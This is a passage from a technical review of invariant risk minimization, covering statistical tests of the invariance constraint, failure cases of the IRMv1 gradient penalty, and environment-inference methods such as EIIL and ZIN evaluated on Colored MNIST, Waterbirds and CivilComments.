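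Both teams simulated a label that was a linear function of the features plus noise, with a constant shift between environments. Four features also differed in their means. Zhu and Zhao ran all the tests on the same data, with 100 features and 2,000 cases per environment, and found these rejection rates in percent:

| Test | No shift | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
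| Zhu and Zhao | 5.6 | 62.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Gao and colleagues, diffusion model | 2.4 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 75.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, mixture density network | 3.8 | 5.4 | 38.2 | 82.0 |
| Reweighted rank test, linear version | 2.6 | 32.2 | 94.0 | 100 |

These results are good judged by the cell count, but the problem is much easier than its 100 dimensions suggest. With this much data, an ordinary linear regression on the features and an environment indicator would detect a shift of 0.2 about 99% of the time. The simulation by Jin and colleagues is also simple, with only two relevant features. These experiments show that a test can work despite irrelevant or linear features. They are weaker evidence that a test can detect a difference that depends on many features in a complicated way.

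In another pair of simulations, the environments had the same expected label but different noise. Zhu and Zhao's test and both versions of Gao and colleagues' test detected the difference reliably once it was large enough. These detections would be false alarms for someone checking the constraint, because it allows noise levels to differ. These tests are therefore too strict for real-valued labels, whereas the generalised covariance measure targets the right quantity. The problem doesn't arise with 0-or-1 labels, because the expected value of such a label determines its whole distribution.

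Gao and colleagues also tried their test on features from a real network. They used ResNet-18, a standard image model, to get 512 features from each photograph of a face, with the person's age as the label. One sample always contained full photographs. The other contained cropped photographs, only the corners of each picture, or pure noise. With 2,000 pictures per sample, their test usually did not reject when the crop kept most of the face. It rejected in more than three quarters of 50 repetitions for the corners and in all 50 for noise. The rank test detected little in any of these cases.

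Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a learned representation. However, the features of a noise image probably lie far from those of any face, and the constraint applies only where the environments overlap. If they barely overlap, the test mostly measures how each generator extrapolates to inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Testing while the representation changes

All of these tests assume a fixed representation, but IRM has to learn one. Every training step changes Φ and therefore h for every picture. The regressions, density ratios or generators from the previous step then no longer match the new h and have to be refitted before testing again.

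Some other conditions avoid part of this difficulty. He et al. mention CIRCE, a kernel statistic that works better as a training penalty than as a test. It applies when the network learns one of the two variables that should be independent and the conditioning variable stays fixed. Matching features within each class has this form, because the conditioning variable is the label. In the Environment Invariance Constraint, the conditioning variable is the learned representation, so both regressions change at every training step.

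Repeated tests also lose their guarantees. Suppose a test has 80% power and training produces ten representations that all violate the constraint. Even with fresh data for each test, the chance that at least one representation passes is 89%. Fresh data would also run out soon, because at 3,000 pictures per test, the 25,000 in each Colored MNIST environment would last for only eight tests. If we reuse the same pictures, training can fit the representation to chance patterns in them, and a 5% significance level no longer means that 5% of valid representations fail.

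Training can also systematically favour representations that violate the constraint in ways a test does not detect. On Colored MNIST, penalising residual covariance does not discourage a network from using colour, because the covariance for colour is already zero.

Even a single test on fresh data can't show that the constraint holds, because failing to reject may only mean the sample is too small. In the regression with one cause and one effect, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 1,000 samples per environment to detect reliably that X₂ violates the constraint. With 100, it would miss the violation about 86% of the time.

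To support the claim that a representation nearly meets the constraint, we have to reverse the test and reject the null hypothesis that the expected labels differ between environments by more than some tolerance. Suppose there are 1,000 cells, the expected labels are all near 0.75, and the constraint holds exactly. To show that the root mean square difference between environments, taken over the cells, is below 0.05, we need about 17,000 pictures per environment for 80% power at the 5% level. Colored MNIST has enough pictures for this. With ten features and ten billion equally common cells, we would need about 800 million pictures per environment, and the result would still cover only the binned features.

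## The gradient penalty that stands in for the constraint

A statistical test of the constraint would need refitting after every training step, so methods that train with IRM use a quantity that takes less compute. IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, replaces the constraint with one derivative per environment and is still in common use. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification, and *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses it as a baseline in a search for concepts inside language models.

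### From two levels of optimisation to one derivative

The full IRM problem has an outer search for Φ and, for each candidate Φ, an inner search for the best predictor in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues removed the inner search in several steps, most of which involve a compromise.

They began by turning the constraint into a cost:

$$\sum_{e} \big[ R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda\, D(w,\Phi,e) \big],$$

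where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With a finite λ, a model can accept some violation in return for a lower error.

To obtain a formula for D, they considered squared error and a linear w. The best w in each environment then has a closed form,

$$w^e = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\Phi\Phi^{\top}\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\, y].$$

This step breaks the equivalence with the constraint, because that equivalence holds only if w can be any function. For example, two environments can have the same best-fitting line even though their expected labels differ at almost every value of h.

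The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w^e, but it behaves badly. Take the regression with one cause and one effect, let Φ(x) be the pair (X₁, cX₂), and let w be (1, 0), so that the model predicts X₁. When c is not zero, the best w^e undoes the scaling by c, and the squared distance is

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\Big)^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\Big).$$

With σ² = 10, this is 1.65 at c = 1 and 83 at c = 0.1. At c = 0 the representation no longer contains X₂, w is optimal, and the distance is 0. The penalty therefore grows without limit as c approaches the right answer and vanishes only when c reaches it exactly, so gradient descent moves c in the wrong direction. (For large c the distance falls to 0.83, not to zero as Arjovsky and colleagues write.)

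"Invariant Risk Minimization" fixes this with a penalty that doesn't require inverting the matrix. The best w satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[Φy], and the new penalty is the squared difference between the two sides. In the example it equals c²σ⁴, or 100c² when σ² = 10, which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches 0. But the penalty now depends on the scale of the features. If we divide Φ by 1,000 and multiply w by 1,000, the predictions stay the same and the penalty shrinks by a factor of a million.

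Fixing w in advance closes this loophole. It costs nothing in principle for a linear w, because any change to a non-zero w can be absorbed into Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues then showed that w can be the single number 1.0, with Φ producing the prediction itself. For a linear predictor vᵀx and convex, differentiable risks, some representation with a shared optimal w yields v exactly when

$$v^{\top}\nabla R^e(v)=0 \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

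One direction holds because v = Φᵀw, and an optimal w makes Φ∇R^e(v) zero. For the other, we can take vᵀx as the only feature. The equation then means that no other multiple of vᵀx has a lower risk. A representation with p features has p normal equations per environment, and this step reduces them to one.

The last step extends the penalty to other losses. For squared error, the violation of the normal equation is proportional to the derivative of the risk with respect to w, so IRMv1 penalises that derivative directly:

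$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

If Φ has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them.

In the regression, the method reaches the right answer when λ is unlimited. For a predictor v₁X₁ + v₂X₂, the condition in each environment is

$$\sigma^2\big(v_1^2+2v_1v_2+2v_2^2-v_1-2v_2\big)+v_2^2=0,$$

which is an ellipse through the origin. The ellipses for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the second of these is the causal rule. Because the solutions are separate points, the problem is not convex, and the result of training can depend on where it starts.

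Squaring the average derivative of a small batch overestimates the penalty on average, because sampling noise adds variance. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the average derivatives from two separate batches. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* does the same with the even-numbered and odd-numbered examples in each environment. It also raises λ from 1 to its final value during training.

### One equation per environment

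For squared error, the derivative in the penalty is 2E[(Φ − y)Φ], so the penalty is zero when

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(\Phi-y)\,\Phi\big] \;=\; \sum_h P_e(h)\,h\,\big(h-m_e(h)\big) \;=\; 0,$$

where m_e(h) is again the expected label at h. The constraint compares m_e(h) across environments at every h. The penalty looks at one weighted average of the gaps between h and m_e(h) in each environment, and positive and negative gaps can cancel.

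Suppose that Φ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The expected labels are 1.2 and 1.9 in one environment and 0.6 and 2.2 in the other. Then

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot(1-1.2)+\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot(2-1.9)=-0.1+0.1=0,$$

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot(1-0.6)+\tfrac12\cdot 2\cdot(2-2.2)=0.2-0.2=0.$$

The penalty is zero in both environments, although the expected labels differ by 0.6 at Φ = 1 and by 0.3 at Φ = 2.

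If the model outputs a and b instead of 1 and 2, the two equations together require b = 2a and either a = 0 or a = 1. So the only useful predictor with zero penalty is the original one, which breaks the constraint. No function of this feature meets the constraint, since even if the output is constant, the average label is 1.55 in one environment and 1.4 in the other.

Two environments give only two equations, however many values the feature takes. If it takes ten values, the model has ten outputs to choose, so the outputs with zero penalty typically form an eight-dimensional surface. Cross-entropy has the same weakness because it also gives only one equation per environment, E[(p − y)Φ] = 0, where Φ is the logit and p is the corresponding probability.

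A non-zero penalty does not show that the constraint fails, either. If Φ is always twice the expected label, the constraint holds, but the penalty is positive because w = 0.5 would be better than w = 1.0. The penalty is related to the constraint only because it measures one aspect of calibration in each environment.

### Networks that fit their training labels

If a network outputs exactly the right label for every training example, Φ − y is zero everywhere, and so is the penalty, whether the network uses the animal's shape, uses the background or has memorised each picture. With cross-entropy the penalty only approaches zero, but it does so quickly as the logits grow with the correct sign. If every logit has size 10 and the correct sign, the squared derivative is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

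Yoshida and Slavakis proved that a nearly perfect fit makes the penalty small. If the total training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative is at most 2Lδ in each environment, where L bounds how fast the derivative changes with w. For squared error, L is twice the average of Φ². A network with outputs near 1 and a squared error of 0.01 therefore has a penalty of at most 0.04, whatever features it uses. Label noise rules out such a low error on new data, but a large network can still reach it on its training data.

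Checking the constraint directly on the training sample would fail in the same way. When every output equals its label, the expected label at each output is that output in every environment, so the sample meets the constraint. The problem comes from checking the model on examples it has already fitted. Computing the penalty on held-out examples from the same environments would reveal the failure. One existing repair prunes the network to reduce its capacity to memorise.

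### Two bits of input and any number of environments

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that remains with unlimited data and any number of environments. In their example, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input X₁ is a copy of y whose sign is flipped with probability 0.1 in every environment, like the digit in Colored MNIST. The input X₂ is a copy of y whose sign is flipped with a probability β that varies between environments, like the colour. The loss is half the squared error.

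By symmetry, we can describe the main solutions by two outputs. Let a be the size of the output when the bits agree and b its size when they disagree, with the sign following X₁ in both cases. If X₁ flips with probability α, the penalty is zero when

$$a^2(1-\alpha-\beta+2\alpha\beta)+b^2(\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta)=a(1-\alpha-\beta)+b(\beta-\alpha).$$

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies the equation for two values of β satisfies it for all of them, and adding a third environment rules out no further predictors. For α = 0.1, the solutions (a, b) are (0, 0), (0.8, 0.8), (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956). The second is the best predictor from X₁ alone, while the last two use X₂.

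Suppose β is 0.2 and 0.3 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. Among predictors with zero penalty, (0.956, 0.294) has the lowest training loss, so IRMv1 with a very large λ selects it.

| Method | Output when the bits agree | Output when they disagree | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.929 | 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.167 | 0.38 |
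| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The test losses match those that Kamath and colleagues report. IRMv1 does worse than the ordinary training it was meant to improve on. When the bits disagree, the expected label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.59 in the other, so full IRM rejects this predictor. The failure is entirely due to the penalty, which is zero even in the test environment.

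The two false solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146. Colored MNIST flips its digit labels with probability 0.25, so this failure does not occur there, at least with squared error and labels of 1 and −1.

### Failures of the constraint itself

A perfect check of the constraint would not prevent every failure. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which y is again 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Each input mixes two groups of hidden Gaussian features:

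$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features z_c have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the mean and variance of the d_e environmental features z_e can change. The mixing loses no information, and data are unlimited.

If the mixing and the representation are both linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor exactly when there are more training environments than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. With fewer environments and linearly independent means, some representation that uses environmental features meets the IRM condition and has lower training error than the invariant predictor.

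For example, suppose there is one invariant feature with mean y and two environmental features, all with variance 1. The environmental features have means 2y and 0 in the first environment, and 0 and 2y in the second. Neither environmental feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so it meets the constraint exactly, both alone and together with the invariant feature. The invariant feature alone predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, the sum 92%, and both together 96%, so full IRM keeps both. If the environmental features have means −2y and 0 in a later environment, the combined predictor is right only 28% of the time.

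No penalty or test could reject the sum, because it satisfies the constraint in every training environment. A third environment with means 2y and 2y would rule it out. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result requires fewer environments than the general-position theorem in the regression section. If 1,000 inputs mix 10 invariant features with 100 environmental ones, it requires 101, while the earlier theorem requires more than 1,090 for a representation of rank 10. Even 101 is far more than most data sets have. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that the IRM objective does not control the rank, on which the earlier theorem's count depends.

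A different problem arises when the invariant features determine the label completely. If the animal's shape always reveals whether it is a cow, the background adds nothing once the shape is known. A representation that keeps both therefore meets the constraint, and a classifier can still give weight to the background. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a fix by Ahuja and others, who add an information bottleneck, a term that favours representations with less information.

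Kamath and colleagues show that IRM can also select a poor representation from those that meet the constraint. It selects the one with the lowest training error, but errors can change between environments even when expected labels do not, so another representation may do better in the new environment.

The nonlinear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues lies between the two kinds of failure. They construct a representation that keeps only the invariant features when z_e is close to where training examples usually fall, and keeps all features otherwise. With 100 environmental features and one choice of the radius, the theorem bounds the proportion of examples that fall outside this region at about four in a million, so a training set of 50,000 would probably contain none. The penalty is therefore tiny, even though it covers the derivative with respect to every coefficient and not just one multiplier.

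In a new environment whose mean is far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the familiar region, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features strongly indicate the wrong label there, and ERM's weights on them suited every training environment, the predictor can be wrong more than 95% of the time. The representation violates the constraint, but only where there are almost no training data, so any check on a realistic sample of those data would miss it.

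This theorem shows that a bad predictor with a nearly perfect objective exists, not that training would find it. The result also depends on the environmental features taking values not seen in training. In Colored MNIST, every combination of digit and colour already occurs in training and only the frequencies change, so there is no unfamiliar region in which the predictor could behave differently. This is one reason good results on Colored MNIST are weak evidence of how a method will perform on photographs.

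### The accuracy term and the case for the penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that some non-invariant predictors would pass a linear check. Their example is a network that always outputs 0. Its penalty is zero whatever the labels are, but its error is usually high, so the accuracy term rules it out. They argued more generally that minimising the error pushes Φ towards outputs for which w = 1.0 is the best of all predictors, not just the best multiplier. They left open whether the two terms together rule out every non-invariant predictor.

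The two-bit example shows when the defence works. If β is 0.3 and 0.4 in training, X₂ is less informative, and the predictor that uses X₁ alone has the lowest training loss among predictors with zero penalty. If β is 0.2 and 0.3, the false solution has the lowest loss among them instead. The defence therefore helps when the spurious feature is fairly weak, which is also when ERM has the least to gain from it.

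For binary labels, Creager and colleagues give a different argument. They fix a model, sort the examples into bins by its output, and look for the division into two environments that makes the penalty largest. Within each bin, that division puts all the examples with y = 1 in one environment and all those with y = 0 in the other. It also violates the constraint as much as possible.

The result links the largest values of the two quantities but does not show that one is zero whenever the other is. The proof squares the discrepancy in each bin and then adds up the bins, whereas IRMv1 adds first and then squares, so the discrepancies can cancel. Creager and colleagues also state that the IRMv1 penalty minimises the sufficiency gap when the representation is a single number. The two-bit predictor is a counterexample, with a penalty of zero and a gap of about 0.09. Their argument supports using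 the penalty to search for environments, as they do, better than it supports using the penalty to confirm that a model is invariant.

### Repairs and analyses in 2025 and 2026

Yoshida and Slavakis square the derivative for each example before averaging over the environment, rather than after, so positive and negative gaps no longer cancel. They combine the environments' penalties in one of two ways. The variance version adds the variance of the penalties across environments to their sum. The worst-case version gives extra weight to the largest penalty and can give negative weight to the others. For example, with two environments and a minimum weight of −1, the combined penalty is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller.

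They tested both on a regression with five causes and five effects, where a number e sets the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights on the causes, then of the weights on the effects.

| Values of e in training | IRMv1 | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487, 0.205 | 0.414, 0.218 | 0.218, 0.131 |
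| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798, 0.464 | 0.503, 0.360 | 0.222, 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418, 0.686 | 1.151, 0.581 | 1.006, 0.564 |

The worst-case version was the most accurate throughout, and the improvement was largest in the middle row. But with the most similar environments, even that version did no better than setting all the weights on the causes to 0, which would give an error of exactly 1 because the correct weights are all 1.

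On Colored MNIST with a large network, the variance version raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%, and the worst-case version raised it to 66.8%. On PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, the variance version gained 0.4 points, much less than the variation between runs. In the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST data, IRMv1's penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy stayed below that of the new versions. Either cancellation or overfitting could explain this.

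Label noise keeps the new penalty above zero even for a perfectly invariant predictor, while a perfect fit to the training labels still gives a penalty of zero. In the regression with one cause and one effect, the penalty for the X₁ rule is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other. The ERM rule, which relies mostly on X₂, has penalties of about 73 and 148. The ERM rule would therefore score better under both versions of the repair. The same problem arises in the regression that Yoshida and Slavakis used. With e at 0.2 and 2, the causal rule has penalties of 0.8 and 80, while a rule that averages the five effects has penalties of about 0.04 and 75. The averaging rule also has a lower training error in both environments, so it is unclear why the weights in the table improved.

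In the simplest model in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, a feature's weight in the prediction is β = uθ, the product of one parameter from each of two layers. When β is small, using the feature lowers the error in proportion to β but raises IRMv1's penalty only in proportion to β². The penalty therefore cannot completely remove a predictive shortcut at any finite penalty strength λ. Some other methods, such as matching the average features across environments, penalise the individual parameters and can set β to exactly zero at a finite strength, but they enforce a different condition from the constraint.

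When IRMv1 can use both inputs in the regression, the weight on the shortcut, X₂, falls slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of λ. Reducing the weight to 0.1 requires a λ of about 16,000, and reducing it to 0.01 requires about 18 million.

The same analysis predicts that the IRMv1 solution can also change abruptly as λ increases. For a single feature, the derivative in the penalty is proportional to β(qβ − c), where c is the feature's average product with the label and q is its average square. This is zero at β = 0 and at β = c/q, the ordinary regression slope. If X₂ is the only input, the total penalty is 0.8 at the pooled slope of 0.97, about 470 at a slope of 0.5, and 0 at a slope of 0. The slope with the lowest objective stays near 0.97 until λ reaches about 80, then jumps almost to 0. Gradient descent that starts near the ERM solution may never get past the high penalty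 between these two slopes.

In experiments with two-layer linear models and ordinary neural networks, IRM's reliance on the shortcut did not fall steadily as λ rose, as the theory predicts. With 256 examples per environment, the methods began to suppress the stable features at lower penalty strengths than with 8,192.

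## Waterbirds: searching for environments that break the constraint

IRM needs environments that differ, but many data sets don't record where each example came from. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that with a single environment, the invariance condition only requires minimising the training error, so IRM becomes ERM.

Waterbirds, a standard test of robustness to spurious features, is a data set of this kind. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training pictures form four very unequal groups:

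| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background alone gives the right answer for 95% of these pictures. A model trained on them can therefore look accurate while doing badly on waterbirds on land.

Creager and colleagues look for environments in such data with environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which fixes a model and searches for the environments in which that model violates the constraint most. IRM instead starts with given environments and learns a representation that meets the constraint.

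### The algorithm

EIIL has five steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example i its own probability qᵢ of belonging to the first environment, starting from random values.
3. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
4. Draw an environment for each example from its final probability.
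5. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

With 0-or-1 labels and cross-entropy, step 3 maximises

$$\Big|\frac1N\sum_i q_i\,(p_i-y_i)\,\Phi_i\Big| \;+\; \Big|\frac1N\sum_i (1-q_i)\,(p_i-y_i)\,\Phi_i\Big|,$$

where Φᵢ is the reference model's logit for example i and pᵢ is the corresponding probability. The product (pᵢ − yᵢ)Φᵢ is negative if the model's guess is right and positive if it is wrong. The expression is therefore largest when one environment takes all the negative terms and the other takes all the positive ones. In other words, the ideal search separates the examples that the reference model gets right from those it gets wrong.

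If the reference model classifies birds by their background, it misclassifies landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The search puts these two groups in one environment, where the background always predicts the wrong class. The bird's shape predicts the class equally well in both environments, so the invariant learner's objective strongly favours using shape.

The search needs a reference model that still makes mistakes. On Waterbirds, ERM eventually reaches 100% accuracy on the training pictures, leaving no mistakes for the search to use. Creager and colleagues therefore stopped training the reference model after one pass through the data. They found that longer training worked less well, and suspect that the network learns easy features such as the background first. The search takes little compute because it uses only the stored logits. On Waterbirds, training the reference model and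 running the search together added 0.4% to the training time.

### Measuring the violation

The sufficiency gap measures how badly a score S(x) violates the constraint in two environments:

$$\Delta(S,e) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_2]\,\Big|.$$

The outer average is over the inputs. For 0-or-1 labels, the gap runs from 0, when the constraint holds, to 1.

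For a classifier that uses only colour on Colored MNIST, the gap is 0.1 in the supplied environments, as explained earlier. Suppose instead that one environment holds every picture whose colour matches its label and the other holds the rest. All the red pictures then have label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second, and the green pictures have the opposite labels. For each colour, the expected label differs by 1 between the environments, so the gap is 1, the largest possible.

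The spurious feature is easier to detect when the environments differ more. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, for one class of shifts, the minimum sample size needed to recover the invariant features is inversely proportional to the square of a measure of how strongly the environments differ. If the environments differed ten times as much by this measure, recovery would require a hundredth of the data.

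Colour takes only two values, but most scores are continuous. For these, Creager and colleagues sort the examples into bins by the model's score and compare average labels within each bin:

$$\sum_b \big(\bar y_{b,1}-\bar y_{b,2}\big)^2,$$

where ȳ with subscripts b and 1 is the average label of the examples in bin b that belong to the first environment. (Their main formula uses the total of the labels rather than the average, although their proof uses averages.) A single score needs few bins, unlike a representation with many dimensions.

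As with the IRMv1 penalty, the difference within a bin is largest when the 1s and the 0s go to separate environments. The measure doesn't determine which environment gets the 1s, and that choice matters a great deal. If the 1s go to the first environment in the red bin and to the second in the green bin, the result is the split by whether colour matches label. If they go to the first environment in both bins, the result is a split by label. Both have a gap of 1 for colour, but they treat the digit very differently:

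| How the pictures are split | Gap for colour | Gap for the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied environments | 0.1 | 0 |
| By whether the label matches the colour | 1 | 0 |
| By the label itself | 1 | 1 |
| By whether the label matches the digit | 0 | 1 |

### Why splitting by label fails

If one environment contains only pictures with label 1 and the other only pictures with label 0, the expected label is 1 in the first and 0 in the second for every value of every representation. Colour, the digit and a constant all fail the constraint. A representation can pass only if none of its values occur in both environments, which on noisy data means memorising the labels. A bad choice of environments can therefore make every useful representation fail, so a large violation by the reference model does not prove that the environments are good.

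Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*. Their method, EDNIL, trains a network with one output per environment and assigns each example to the output that predicts it best. An extra term in the loss discourages environments that depend on the label. They tested EDNIL on census records altered so that race and sex predict income in training, with the relation reversed in the hardest test. Without the extra term, the environments collapsed into the labels and accuracy on that test was 41.3%, compared with 77.5% with the term and 40.7% for ERM.

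### The results from 2021

Creager and colleagues used IRM as the final step on Colored MNIST, on a synthetic regression and on altered census records like those above. On Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, they used group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which minimises the largest error among the groups it is given and does not enforce the constraint. The last column of the table shows the same final method's results when environment or group labels were supplied.

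| Data set and measure | Final method | ERM | EIIL | Labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | IRM | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | GroupDRO | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | GroupDRO | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points, while average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. On Colored MNIST, the inferred environments worked slightly better than the supplied ones, as the larger sufficiency gap would suggest.

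On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues chose the settings of every method, including the reference model, by worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, they reused settings from earlier work that had relied on a validation set with more evenly sized groups. They acknowledge that such data will usually be unavailable and that their results are therefore optimistic.

Huang and colleagues tested EIIL on Waterbirds without this help, choosing settings by accuracy on held-out data with the same mix of groups as the training data. EIIL then scored 68.6% on waterbirds on land, compared with 72.8% for ERM and 78.6% for EDNIL. Validation accuracy was a poor guide to how long to train the reference model. Training it for 500 steps instead of 100 raised EIIL's validation accuracy from 94.7% to 95.8% but led to much worse results on the test groups.

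The CivilComments result provides little evidence about the search, because the reference model selected by tuning gave every comment the same prediction. Its errors were all the comments of one class, so the environments were the class labels. This split makes every useful representation fail the constraint, but it is harmless for GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the class with the larger error. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) explains why balancing the classes helps on this data set. The groups in CivilComments are imbalanced mostly because toxic comments are rare, whereas in Waterbirds the rare groups lie within each class.

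Balancing also accounts for some of the benefit when IRM is the final step. IRM gives each environment's average error equal weight, however few examples the environment has. If Colored MNIST is split by whether colour matches label, the 15% of pictures that don't match get half the total weight. By weight, colour then matches the label exactly half the time and doesn't help predict it once the digit is known, so ordinary training on the reweighted pictures would learn to use the digit without any invariance penalty.

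An experiment on the census records supports this explanation. IRM on the inferred environments had a test accuracy of 79.8%. With the weights but no penalty, accuracy fell to 69.2%, while IRM on random environments scored 17.6%. Most of the improvement over random environments therefore came from the weights, though the penalty added 10.6 points.

### When the reference model is already right

EIIL trains the final model to ignore whatever the reference model relied on, so it helps only if that was the wrong feature.

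Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the amount of label noise in Colored MNIST. At the usual 25%, the digit predicts the label less well than colour does, so ERM learns colour. At 5%, the digit predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and colour 85%, so ERM learns the digit. The reference model's mistakes are then the images with flipped labels, and the search produces the split in the last row of the table of splits. In that split, colour meets the constraint and the digit violates it as badly as possible. An ideal invariant learner would therefore use colour, and its accuracy would be 10% once the colours reversed, compared with 95% for the ERM model it was meant to improve on.

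In the experiment, EIIL did as well as or better than IRM with the supplied environments when label noise was above 20%. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-written rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, which shows that the choice of reference model caused the poorer results at low noise.

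Mislabelled examples cause a different problem on data like Waterbirds. If 5% of the landbirds on land were mislabelled, about 175 of them would look like waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 real members. A reference model that relies on the background would get all of them wrong, so most of that apparent group would be labelling errors.

### Why pooled data are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that the problem goes beyond any one algorithm. They compare two ways of producing data with a digit, a colour and a label, each with two environments of equal size:

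- In the first, the digit matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- In the second, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the digit matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

The digit is the invariant feature in the first case, and colour is the invariant feature in the second. But in both cases, when the environments are pooled, the digit matches the label 75% of the time, colour matches it 85% of the time, and the two features are independent given the label. The pooled distributions are therefore identical, so an algorithm that receives only inputs and labels must treat the two cases alike and will be wrong in at least one.

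Lin and colleagues built a data set for each case and reversed the unstable feature in the test environment. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Digit is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discards colour both times. Only IRM, which is given the environments, does well in both columns. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that any pooled distribution containing spurious features could have come from another process with different invariant features.

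Environment inference can still work despite the theorem, but its success depends on an assumption about the data. EIIL assumes that ERM learns the spurious feature, which is true of Colored MNIST and partly true of Waterbirds.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar impossibility argument for graphs such as molecules. It then assumes that the same part of the graph, either the invariant or the spurious one, is more strongly related to the label in every environment. This rules out some ambiguous cases, but not the example from Lin and colleagues, where the spurious feature is stronger than the invariant one in both environments of the first case and weaker in both environments of the second. Someone would still have to know which case applies.

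### Using extra information

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose is to use an additional variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. Their method, ZIN, looks for the split that violates the constraint most while training the model to reduce the violation. Unlike EIIL, it can assign examples to environments only on the basis of Z. Under some further assumptions, it identifies the invariant features if two conditions hold:

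- Once the invariant features are known, no split based on Z gives further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some split based on Z changes its relation to the label.

Both conditions are also necessary, in the sense that the method can drop an invariant feature if the first fails and keep a spurious one if the second fails. Splitting the examples by label violates the first condition. So does giving each example its own free probability, as EIIL does, because those probabilities can encode the labels.

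In one simulation, an invariant feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while a spurious feature matched it in 99.9% of examples from the first half of the period and 70% from the second. ZIN, given only the time of each example, had a worst-case test accuracy of 85.4%, almost the same as the 85.5% IRM achieved when given the half each example came from. ERM achieved 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

The choice of Z also matters on real data. When trained on satellite data from elsewhere to classify land cover in Africa, ZIN scored 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker climate result to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition. On a task of detecting smiles in photographs of faces, with gender as the spurious feature, ZIN's worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with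 one additional annotation to 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024), a later method, TIVA, instead uses the extra variables as inputs to the model.

### Finding environments without annotated validation data

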